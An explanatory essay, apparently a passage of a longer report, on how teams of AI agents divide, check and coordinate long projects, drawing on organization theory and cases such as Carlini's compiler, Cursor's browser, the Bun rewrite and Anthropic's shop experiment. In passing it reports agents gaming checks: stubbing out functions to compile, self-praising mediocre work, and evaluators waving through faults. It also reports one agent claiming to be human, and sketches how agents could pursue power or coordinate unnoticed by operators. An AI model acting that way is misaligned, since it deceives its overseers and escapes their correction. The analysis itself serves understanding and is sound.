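On larger tasks, repeated runs of the same model normally have correlated results. In Fithian's analysis, which Zhao cites, when METR runs a model several times on the same task, 83% of the sets of runs either all succeed or all fail. If the runs were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. Runs that all fail don't necessarily fail in the same way, so comparing them might still show that something is wrong. But it would not show the right answer, and asking the same model again would be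 unlikely to help.

A check protects better against errors when it uses a different method from the original work. More proofreaders might not have noticed that *bondmaid* was missing from the Oxford English Dictionary, but someone comparing the proofs with another dictionary's word list probably would have.

### A compiler that sixteen agents could not divide

The Claude compiler project shows how much agents can do with a different kind of check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents on the project at once. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks in early 2026, at a cost of just under $20,000.

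At first the work was easy to divide. Carlini had collected large sets of small test programs, and a compiler either handles such a program correctly or doesn't. Each agent picked a different failing test and recorded its choice in a file so that no other agent would pick it. Since the agents tended to spend hours running tests, Carlini gave them an option to run only a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so the team still covered all the tests.

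Progress stopped when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was one enormous test, and all they learned from it was that the kernel didn't work. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they were no more useful than one agent would have been.

Carlini made the task divisible again by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it didn't, the fault was among them, and compiling some of them with GCC instead would narrow it down. The agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another technique.

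This success depended on GCC, a working compiler that people had already written. The agents could test any piece of their own work by substituting it for a piece of GCC's. Someone building the first compiler for a new kind of machine would have no working compiler to compare with. The agents also depended on Carlini, who saw why they were stuck and wrote the new test. He says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and that the tests had to be nearly perfect because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

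The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, but it had limits that Carlini couldn't get the agents to overcome. For one stage of starting up an ordinary PC, Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code, and the compiler produced over 60, so it used GCC for that stage instead. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before, because the parts of the compiler still depended on one another even though the tests had been divided up. Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from saving such changes, but the problem never fully went away.

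### A separate critic

Many products have no trusted reference to check them against, as a compiler has in GCC, so someone has to judge them. When Anthropic asked agents to assess their own work, the agents praised it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. The harness behind the working video-game program therefore had a separate evaluator to check the builder's work.

The planner left technical details out of its specification because a mistake in them would have spread into everything built on it. Before each stage of work, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. For the game level editor, they agreed on 27 tests. The evaluator then used the program as a customer would and sent back a list of faults. The stage failed if the work fell below the minimum on any of several criteria.

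Separating the two roles wasn't enough to make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. He still found this much easier than making a builder critical of its own work. But he supplied most of the evaluator's standards himself, whereas Carlini got his from GCC.

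When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, he removed parts of the harness one at a time to see which were still needed. The builder no longer needed the work divided into stages, and worked coherently for over two hours on a program for composing music. The evaluator now checked the program only after the builder thought it was done. It had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still caught serious gaps in the music program. For example, the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and the user couldn't move clips of music. The planner was also still useful, because the builder attempted less without it.

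This was one engineer's experience with a handful of programs, so it can't show how quickly the need for checking will shrink. It does suggest that the need shifts to harder work as models improve, which is a problem if checks are least reliable for that work.

### Goals that resist division

The same engineer had tried the evaluator on web page design, which has no right answer. He wrote criteria such as originality and craft, and gave the evaluator examples of how he would score designs. Scores generally rose over five to fifteen rounds, but he regularly preferred a version from the middle to the last one. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one look. The agents were improving what the evaluator measured, which was only roughly what he wanted. The evaluator was also less help in judging the music program's songs, because Claude can't hear.

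METR's evidence also supports this. In the original study, failed runs suggested that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information. Code can pass every automatic test and still be something nobody would want to use, and METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by such tests.

Late feedback causes a different difficulty. An agent trying to improve a town's schools over ten years can divide the work into parts, such as hiring teachers and choosing textbooks, but it won't know for years whether its choices were good. By then, so much else will have changed that it may be impossible to tell which choices caused the results. It can't go back and make the first year's decisions again, let alone make them a hundred times and compare the outcomes. It could use a quicker measure as a guide, such as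 test scores after one term, but then it might raise the scores without improving the schools.

A plan to gain power over people would include some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. Breaking into a computer system gives quick and clear feedback, since the intruder either gets in or doesn't. Agents could divide up the search for a weakness and try again after each failure. It is much harder to tell whether an ally will stay loyal, or whether the people in charge have become suspicious and are hiding it. A failed attempt may also alert them, which would make the next one harder. Dividing the plan into parts and checking each one would make an agent much better at the technical work, but the agent would still depend on its own judgement for the rest.

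## Division of labour and management

Hora divided his watches into small units, but he assembled every unit himself. With nine assistants, his shop could have worked on ten units at once. Each assistant could have specialized in one kind of unit and become faster with practice, without having to understand the whole watch.

Parallel work saves time only on steps that don't have to wait for one another. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, with 20 of them spent on steps that must be done in order. Ten people would need at least 28 days, 20 for the ordered steps and eight for the rest, and a thousand people would still need more than 20.

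Specialization can save much more. Adam Smith's example in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) was a workshop where ten men shared out the steps of making a pin and produced over 48,000 pins a day. He doubted that any of them could have made 20 a day alone. He thought the group made more partly because a man who repeats one step all day gets very good at it. Copies of a language model don't improve with practice from one session to the next, but they can still specialize if each has different instructions, tools and files. The harness can also use different models for different jobs.

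### How an organization narrows its members' decisions

Herbert Simon explained the advantage of narrow jobs in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), long before he wrote about the watchmakers. He treated a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from factual premises, about how things are and what an action would cause, and value premises, about what to aim for. Nobody has the time or knowledge to work out every premise behind even a modest decision, but an organization can supply most of them.

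An insurance clerk, for example, has to decide whether to pay a claim for a flooded kitchen. According to the company's manual, it covers flooding from burst pipes but not from rivers, and an assessor has reported that a pipe burst. Claims above £5,000 must go to a supervisor, but this one is for £3,000, so the clerk can decide it herself. She approves the payment without having to inspect the kitchen, work out why the company excludes rivers or consider whether it can afford the claim.

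Simon described several ways an organization supplies its members with premises for their decisions. It divides the work so that each member attends to one part, sets standard practices, gives orders, passes information along fixed channels, and trains people so that they bring suitable premises with them. A clerk could forget every case she handled last week and still treat this week's cases the same way, because the manual hasn't changed. People with limited memory and attention can therefore produce orderly action on a scale that none of them could plan. The disadvantage is that clerks who follow the manual will all repeat any error in it, the most careful ones most consistently.

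The instructions and files that a harness gives an agent are premises in Simon's sense. An agent that receives one task, the relevant files and a test for success doesn't need to remember the project. But someone else has to choose the task and the test, and keep them consistent with those given to other workers.

### The cost of coordination

If any two workers may need to talk to each other, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 possible communication channels. Ten workers have 45 and twenty have 190, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of channels.

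Suppose everyone in a team works eight hours a day and spends half an hour talking to each colleague. In a team of eight, each person spends three and a half hours talking and has four and a half left, so the team does 36 hours of other work a day. With nine people the total is still 36 hours, with ten it falls to 35, and with seventeen it is zero because talking takes up the whole day.

Management can reduce the time spent talking. If one of the seventeen becomes a manager and the others talk only to her, each of the sixteen has seven and a half hours left, and together they do 120 hours of work. The manager's day is now full, so a larger team would need a second layer of managers. The workers also no longer talk to one another, so they depend on her to notice when two of them are doing the same job.

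Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, gave the best-known warning about these problems in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The new people have to learn about the project from those already busy with it, someone has to divide the work again, and a larger team has to spend more time communicating. The first problem differs for AI agents, because a new agent can read a project's files in minutes without interrupting anyone, but every new session has to read them again.

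The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a general theory of such costs in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). Smith had argued that the size of the market limits specialization, since a village can't support a full-time maker of pinheads. Becker and Murphy pointed out that a large city has many paediatricians who do much the same work, even though the market is large enough for them to divide childhood illnesses more finely among themselves. In their model, narrower jobs make each worker more productive, but a larger team of specialists costs more to coordinate, and specialization stops where the extra cost equals the extra benefit. Coordination costs here include those of conflicts of interest and shirking as well as communication. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends that designers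 of AI systems make the same comparison, weighing what each additional agent adds against what it costs.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried to find the limit by experiment. They had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, and counted the tokens used. The average per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as agents were added, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to do the job. These counts don't establish the best team size, because they also leave out how good the programs were and how long they took to build. In a separate test, a team organized around a coordinator, following a plan borrowed from Brooks, did about as well as existing systems and used about as many tokens. It took longer, though, and speed is one of the main reasons for using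 a team.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes software for writing code with AI, described an attempt to have agents build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* explains that the company expected a fixed plan to be too rigid for a large project, so it first gave all the agents equal status, with no managers, and let them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

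Agents kept the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while they held it, and others changed the file without it. The twenty agents avoided 190 separate conversations, one for each pair, but even when the lock worked, they got only as much done as two or three agents would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then let any agent read the file at any time, and rejected a change only if the file had been altered since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project could go on for a long time without making progress. Lin blames the lack of a hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for a hard problem or for making the whole project work. A human committee can fail in the same way when its members correct the minutes instead of drafting the policy.

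The next version separated the roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and handed in the result, without coordinating with other workers or thinking about the whole project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began with fresh agents. Lin says this solved most of the coordination problems, though the system still needed the restarts to stop agents from drifting. Cursor didn't report tests of each change separately, so it is unclear whether the planners, the narrower jobs or the restarts helped most.

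In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Lin said that the project peaked at about 2,000 agents running at once. A group that size has 1,999,000 possible communication channels between pairs of agents, but only 1,999 if every agent except the top one reports to a single other agent. Lin also said that most changes did not conflict, because the planners divided the work so that agents rarely edited the same code at the same time.

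The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. People could stop a run but not steer it. But they had chosen the goal, and had experimented a lot with the agents' instructions to get them to cooperate and stay focused. The agents also had the official specifications for web pages, and could compare screenshots of their results with correct ones.

The agents made their own decisions on points the instructions didn't cover. Lin hadn't told them how much of the browser they had to write from scratch, a missing premise in Simon's terms, and they used an existing library to lay out parts of a page. One agent was waiting for others to finish the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs inside web pages, so it brought in someone else's engine as a stopgap. Another turned JavaScript off. Each choice made sense for the task at hand, but together they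 left the browser less original and less complete than the goal suggested.

Outsiders were sceptical at first because the project's automatic builds were failing and it had no build instructions. The builds may have failed partly because Lin deliberately let agents submit code with small errors. Requiring every change to be perfect would have made agents wait again, and he said that others usually fixed the errors within a few changes. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post with the same title as Lin's, that he got the browser running once Cursor had added instructions. Google's home page looked mostly right, except for badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign beside one. His own site was legible, with some misplaced quotation marks. Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow when Lin demonstrated them a few days later. Cursor had not set out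 to make a browser for people to use, and Willison was impressed that it worked this well.

The amount of code makes the achievement look larger than it was. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a browser that one critic of the project built with a single agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code and could display web pages without any borrowed Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines by then. Nobody seems to have tested both browsers on the same pages, so it is unclear how much more Cursor's could do, but it was surely not eighty times as much. The critic also directed the single agent throughout, which may have replaced much of the planning that the swarm did for itself.

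Lin reports that some of the designs Cursor borrowed from the study of human organizations didn't work for agents. For example, Cursor added an integrator to check quality and settle conflicts between workers, but removed it because the workers could already settle conflicts themselves and it delayed more work than it helped. Lin concludes that too little structure leads to conflict, duplicated work and drift, while too much makes the system fragile. Cursor also chose models by role. It found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though the latter was trained specifically for coding.

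### One engineer and 64 agents

A much more closely supervised project took place in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, his widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that the agents, about 64 at a time, translated 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

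Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent made the corrections.

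The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and one used a command that sets aside everyone's unfinished changes. Another brought the changes back, and then an agent ran a command that throws them away. Sumner had Claude add a rule against all such commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked for everything to compile, agents put empty functions in place of those that wouldn't. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Within a few hours, both practices had stopped.

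For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for problems and had Claude change the procedure that had produced them. He rarely corrected the code by hand. This resembles Simon's description of a manager, who influences thousands of decisions by changing their premises but makes few himself. Sumner also decided when the work was good enough to adopt, after checking that the tests were really running.

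Bun already had tests that made over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The Rust version eventually passed them all on six types of computer. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that did necessary work in Zig was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs. Two reviewers missed mistakes like this. Both were copies of the model that wrote the code, so the errors may be correlated.

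Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of its models before its release, so he isn't a neutral witness. But Willison, an outsider, found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun in the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This confirms that the new Bun is in use, but it doesn't test the estimate of a year's work. Bun turned out better than Cursor's browser, but Sumner's supervision can't explain the whole difference, because translating a working program is much easier than building one from a specification.

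### The same task with one agent and with several

Neither project repeated its work with a single agent, so neither shows what the extra agents contributed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on six sets of tasks. It gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools, instructions and total amount of computing. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program simply put their answers together. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals until they agreed. The fourth had a coordinator but also let the workers talk to one another.

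On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%. One agent in the team could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and every kind of team did worse. The team whose agents worked separately succeeded only 17% of the time.

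One of the game's tasks, making a stone wall, shows why. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the available materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents couldn't work in parallel, and their discussion used up computing they needed for planning.

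Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, using more agents had almost no effect (−0.3%). Teams whose members worked separately did worst overall, succeeding 37% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a single agent and 46.3% for teams with a coordinator. Having a coordinator compare and check the work therefore seems to matter more than having several agents do it.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help less once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds, better models will need teams less for any given task, much as Opus 4.6 needed fewer parts of Anthropic's harness. The pattern did not always hold. On a set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, and a team of agents debating as equals did slightly better. Two of the six task sets used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, too few to measure small differences.

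These results are a poor guide to projects that last weeks. The computing budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, whereas Cursor used trillions in total. With so few tokens, each message between agents leaves less room for reasoning, and no context window comes close to filling up, which removes a major reason to divide a long project. A company that wants a program in a week instead of a year may also be willing to pay for a lot of wasted discussion. The experiment does show that a team has no advantage in itself when the work can't be divided. The same thing happened when Carlini's 16 agents all ran into the same bug in their compiler.

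*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. For example, agents repeated finished steps, ignored what another agent had told them, or failed to ask when an instruction was unclear. A human manager would recognize all of these. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old, so the failures may have become rarer. But Cursor's agents still forgot to release locks, and Sumner's still disrupted one another's work.

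Two updates from 2026 look more closely at communication. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* classifies what goes wrong when agents discuss a problem over several rounds and reach the wrong answer. It examines only failed discussions, so some of these faults may be just as common in successful ones. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* considers agents that each keep private information. Such a team has no shared conversation to lose, but failing to ask for clarification does more damage, and a new kind of failure appears when nobody finds out that one agent had the ability the others needed.

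Cursor's and Sumner's agents worked openly on shared code, and a planner or a person assigned their jobs. Agents pursuing a goal that their operators had not approved might lack some of these advantages. Unless they found a place to share their work unnoticed, they would be more like the teams with private information and would probably coordinate less well than these two projects suggest.

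## Routines and memory in organizations whose members change

If a project lasts longer than a career, the work has to carry on in much the same way after the people doing it leave. Work on the Oxford English Dictionary continued this way through the deaths of three chief editors. Organizations maintain this continuity largely through routines, which are repeated patterns of action that persist when their members change.

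At a small newspaper, for example, reporters send in their stories by four o'clock, a sub-editor cuts them, a lawyer reads anything about a court case, and the pages go to the printer at nine. If the sub-editor leaves, stories still arrive at her desk by four the next day, and the lawyer still expects them by six. Her replacement learns the job in a few weeks, partly because the rest of the staff keep doing their own jobs as before.

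A routine is what people regularly do together, whether or not anyone has written it down. A habit belongs to one person, so the old sub-editor takes hers with her when she leaves. A rule states what people should do, but they may ignore it. The newspaper's handbook might require the lawyer to read every story, although for years he has read only the risky ones. A record stores information but has no effect until somebody reads it.

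### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared an organization's routines to a person's skills in *Skills*, a chapter of their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In a skilled performance, finishing one step triggers the next, and the performer makes most of the choices without noticing. A touch-typist can type "through" without thinking but has to slow down to type the same letters backwards. Swimmers stay afloat partly by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, and most don't know they do it.

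The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. Someone could memorize a paragraph on landing an aeroplane in a few minutes of study and still be unable to land one. Nelson and Winter add that people who weren't pilots have occasionally landed small planes with instructions over the radio, so instructions can convey more when the stakes are high. Usually, though, a learner has to practise while somebody points out mistakes.

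An organization's tacit knowledge may also be spread over several people. At the newspaper, the sub-editor knows which reporter exaggerates, and the reporters know which phrases the lawyer will cross out. Nobody could write down the whole procedure, because nobody knows all of it. But if the sub-editor is replaced, the remaining staff train the new one through their ordinary work. When she lets an exaggeration through, for example, the lawyer sends the story back, and she learns from the correction. This wouldn't work if most of the staff had left at the same time.

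Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, point out that routines pass on the lessons of an organization's history without the history itself. A new lawyer reads the court stories because the last one did, and may never hear about the lawsuit that started the practice. This saves him time but keeps him from knowing when the reason for the practice has gone.

Experience can also keep an organization using a poor routine. Suppose the newspaper's staff can lay out a page in two hours by an old method. A new method would take three hours on the first day but only one after a month's practice. If they try it for a day, they will go back to the old method, get still better at it and have even less reason to switch. Levitt and March call this a competency trap.

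### Traditions in the laboratory

A stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move, and people's estimates of how far it moved depend heavily on what others say. In 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to create a small tradition. They put collaborators, posing as ordinary participants, into groups with genuine ones. The collaborators said the light moved 15 or 16 inches, whereas groups without collaborators settled on about 4. After each round of judgments, a newcomer replaced one collaborator, until only genuine participants remained.

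The exaggerated estimates persisted through several replacements after the last collaborator had left. But newcomers gave somewhat lower estimates than the people they had learned from, and the group's estimates soon fell towards the usual level.

In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the invented tradition had been too far-fetched to last. They ran a similar experiment in the 1970s with groups of four high-school students. Groups without collaborators settled on about 4 to 6 inches. The collaborators' estimates ranged from 9 to 15 inches in a moderate version and from 15 to 21 inches in an extreme version.

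In the first round without collaborators, 91% of estimates were still within the collaborators' range in the moderate version, and 63% in the extreme one. By the fourth round, these figures were 72% and 5%. If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the room by then had met a collaborator, so the students in the moderate version were keeping up a standard they had learned entirely from other students. The moderate standard faded too, and by the eighth round only 27% of estimates were within the range. Each version had only two groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the versions in the fourth round is very large.

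MacNeil and Sherif also describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) that used a more practical task. Without communicating, three men each had to choose a number from 0 to 10 so that the numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. If the target was 14, for example, the first man could give 10, the second could make up the difference and the third could give 0. The experimenters assigned each group an easy or a difficult procedure and then replaced its members one at a time, for 11 generations.

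The groups that started with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, even though the experimenters had explained the original procedure to every newcomer. The groups that started with an easy procedure kept it throughout, although other procedures would have been just as easy. So a practice can last without being better than the alternatives, but explaining it to newcomers may not be enough to preserve it if it takes a lot of effort.

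The participants had little reason to care about these traditions, but MacNeil and Sherif note that people can hold on to political and religious attitudes for generations, even after circumstances change and the attitudes no longer suit them. Caldwell and Millen report in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* that groups with changing members can build on what earlier members learned, so replacing members doesn't always weaken a practice.

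### How organizations forget

Factories usually become more efficient with practice. Levitt and March describe studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War, which found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the total number built rose. If the first airframe costs C₁ and a is a constant, the nth costs about:

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

If a is 0.32, for example, the cost falls by a fifth each time total output doubles. If the first airframe took 100,000 hours of labour, the second would take about 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,000. Most studies of such curves attribute more of the improvement to the factory's total output than to the growing experience of individual workers. This suggests that much of the learning is in things that new workers inherit, such as the factory's tools, layout and routines.

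The formula assumes that a factory never loses experience. If this factory lost half of its accumulated experience during a long pause, the ninth airframe would take about 60,000 hours instead of just under 50,000.

In an extreme case of forgetting, the US government lost the knowledge of how to make a material code-named Fogbank. A government plant had made it in the 1980s, and it was needed again when the government began to renew its W76 nuclear warheads in 2000. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The production facilities were also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

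The agency recognized the danger and planned to build a new facility early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime and look for a substitute material. But the new facility opened about a year late, and work at the pilot plant stopped for a time because the agency had moved the money to other weapons. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. It had noted in a review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

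In March 2007, it discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort to fix them failed. The first renewed warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The extra costs came to $69 million. About a third of this went on Fogbank and another third on a new attempt to develop a substitute. The rest kept an assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice, so that they didn't lose their skills too.

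The auditors blamed management for the delay and the cost, but they also listed the lost knowledge among the reasons making Fogbank was so risky. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise, but better managers would still have had to recover the lost knowledge. A routine preserves knowledge only while people keep performing it. Once production stopped, the agency depended on records and people's memories, and it had kept little of either.

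### Remembering the projects that were finished

GAO also audited two other weapon renewals. The W87 warhead cost over $300 million more than planned and ran about two years late. The B61 bomb met its deadline, but only because the military dropped a requirement, the agency could reuse material from dismantled bombs, and there were about two-thirds fewer bombs to renew. The cost of each bomb almost doubled, and the finished bombs still didn't meet all the objectives.

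None of the three programmes went to plan, even though a large permanent organization ran them. But auditors tend to look at programmes in trouble, so three audits can't show how often long projects succeed. Measuring that would require listing projects when they begin and following all of them, including those later abandoned.

Most people's examples of long projects are the great medieval cathedrals, mainly the finished ones. Cologne Cathedral, begun in 1248, stood half-built for about three centuries before its completion in 1880. Beauvais Cathedral never got its nave. Most churches whose builders gave up early have disappeared, so people can't visit them.

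Looking only at finished projects can mislead people about why projects succeed. Suppose builders began 100 cathedrals and finished 20, and 90 of the 100 had a permanent workshop that trained new masons. If the workshops made no difference, about 18 of the 20 finished cathedrals would still have had one. Someone who visited only those 20 might conclude that the workshops were why they were finished, without knowing that about 72 of the 80 unfinished cathedrals had them too.

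Examples of AI agents at work have the same weakness, because companies choose which long runs to write about. The compiler, the browser and the translation of Bun show what agents can do with a lot of help, but not how many similar attempts failed.

### A shop that had to follow procedures

In June 2025, Anthropic published an account of a failed experiment, then changed the arrangements and tried again. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had put a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt. It ran the shop alone and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

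Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, could use a web browser to compare suppliers and could always see what it had paid for each item. It also had to follow procedures. In the first phase, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately. In the second, its instructions were to check both with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

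Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most, and describes procedures and checklists as a kind of institutional memory that helps workers avoid common mistakes. In Levitt and March's terms, Claudius received the lesson without the history. It didn't need to remember any particular bad sale, because the people running the experiment had remembered and changed its instructions.

Money-losing weeks became rare at the shop as the second phase went on. But the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, and the customers, who were Anthropic employees, had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

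Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. After that, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount would have. Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

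The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, which probably explains why they missed the same things. When an engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, both agents were ready to sign the contract. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law forbids trading in onion futures. A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because that agent's job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's, while the manager mostly gave a second opinion from the same model.

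People still stocked the shelves, rescued the agents from bad deals and approved every purchase, since Claudius could not pay suppliers itself. After a confused vote on the manager's name, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive, and the organizers had to restore Seymour Cash to the post.

### A simulated year in an IT company

In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a whole software company with 15 agents, divided into a boss, managers and workers. The agents broke the company's yearly goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. They saved the results of each task in a shared store, where agents could look them up for later tasks. Each entry recorded who had done the task and which earlier results it relied on.

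Zhu and colleagues ran the company with six language models, all fairly old by 2026. With the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents completed 82% of the items in their monthly plans on time and 93% eventually. With GLM-4-Flash, they eventually completed only 68% of the items in their weekly plans, and their monthly plans were too poorly structured to score. The company had the same roles and procedures with every model, so good organization didn't make up for a weak model.

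These completion rates are probably generous. Language models judged whether the agents had completed each item, and they were allowed to count partial work if it clearly contributed to the item's purpose. Some of the work was also easier than it would be in a real company. In one sample task, an agent had to improve the company's advertising and was told to generate synthetic data on how well different search terms performed. A real marketing department would have to run the advertisements to get that data, and might find that nobody clicked on them.

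The researchers didn't remove parts of the system one at a time, because they considered the parts too closely connected. They also didn't run other multi-agent systems through the whole year for comparison, so it is unclear whether the hierarchy, the layered plans or the shared store kept the work consistent. The researchers present the system as a way to study organizations under controlled conditions, not as a copy of a particular firm. The experiment suggests that agents can keep a year of simulated plans and documents reasonably consistent, but a real company also has to find customers and pay its staff.

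### New sessions and new staff

An organization made up of AI agents has very high turnover, because every new session is a newcomer. In some ways, this turnover should do less damage than it does among people. A new session of the same model has the same abilities as the one it replaces, whereas a new employee may be less talented than their predecessor. Those abilities include any that the model couldn't explain, so a restart alone can't destroy its tacit knowledge.

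A change of model is the closer equivalent to a change of staff. The new model has different strengths and weaknesses, and procedures written for the old one may become unnecessary, as the restarts did with Claude Opus 4.5. A team that keeps such procedures only because they once worked is close to a competency trap.

Turnover among agents can also be more abrupt than in the laboratory experiments, which replaced one person at a time so that newcomers could learn from those who stayed. When an agent working alone restarts, there is no one left for it to learn from. A team of agents could stagger its restarts so that some members always had recent experience of the work. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same arbitrary convention, then restarting one team all at once and the other team one agent at a time.

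People who join an organization sometimes notice faults that the existing staff no longer see. A new session of an AI agent is less likely to do this if it has the same blind spots as the previous session. It may read a bad procedure for the first time and still find it sensible, much as Seymour Cash approved of the onion contract.

A long series of similar successors may also drift towards whatever they would have done anyway. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a guide to software for behavioural experiments, summarizes a study by Kalish and colleagues (2007) in which people learned how two quantities were related. Each person's test answers became the next person's training examples. Over time, the answers reverted to what the learners tended to believe before the experiment.

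If an agent learns a practice only from its predecessor's example, the practice could drift in the same way. Suppose each session shifts it a fifth of the way towards the model's preference. After ten sessions, about 11% (0.8^10) of the original difference would remain. A fixed instruction file would slow this drift, because every session would start from the same text. But the groups in Weick and Gilfillan's experiment abandoned their difficult procedures even though every newcomer had received the original instructions.

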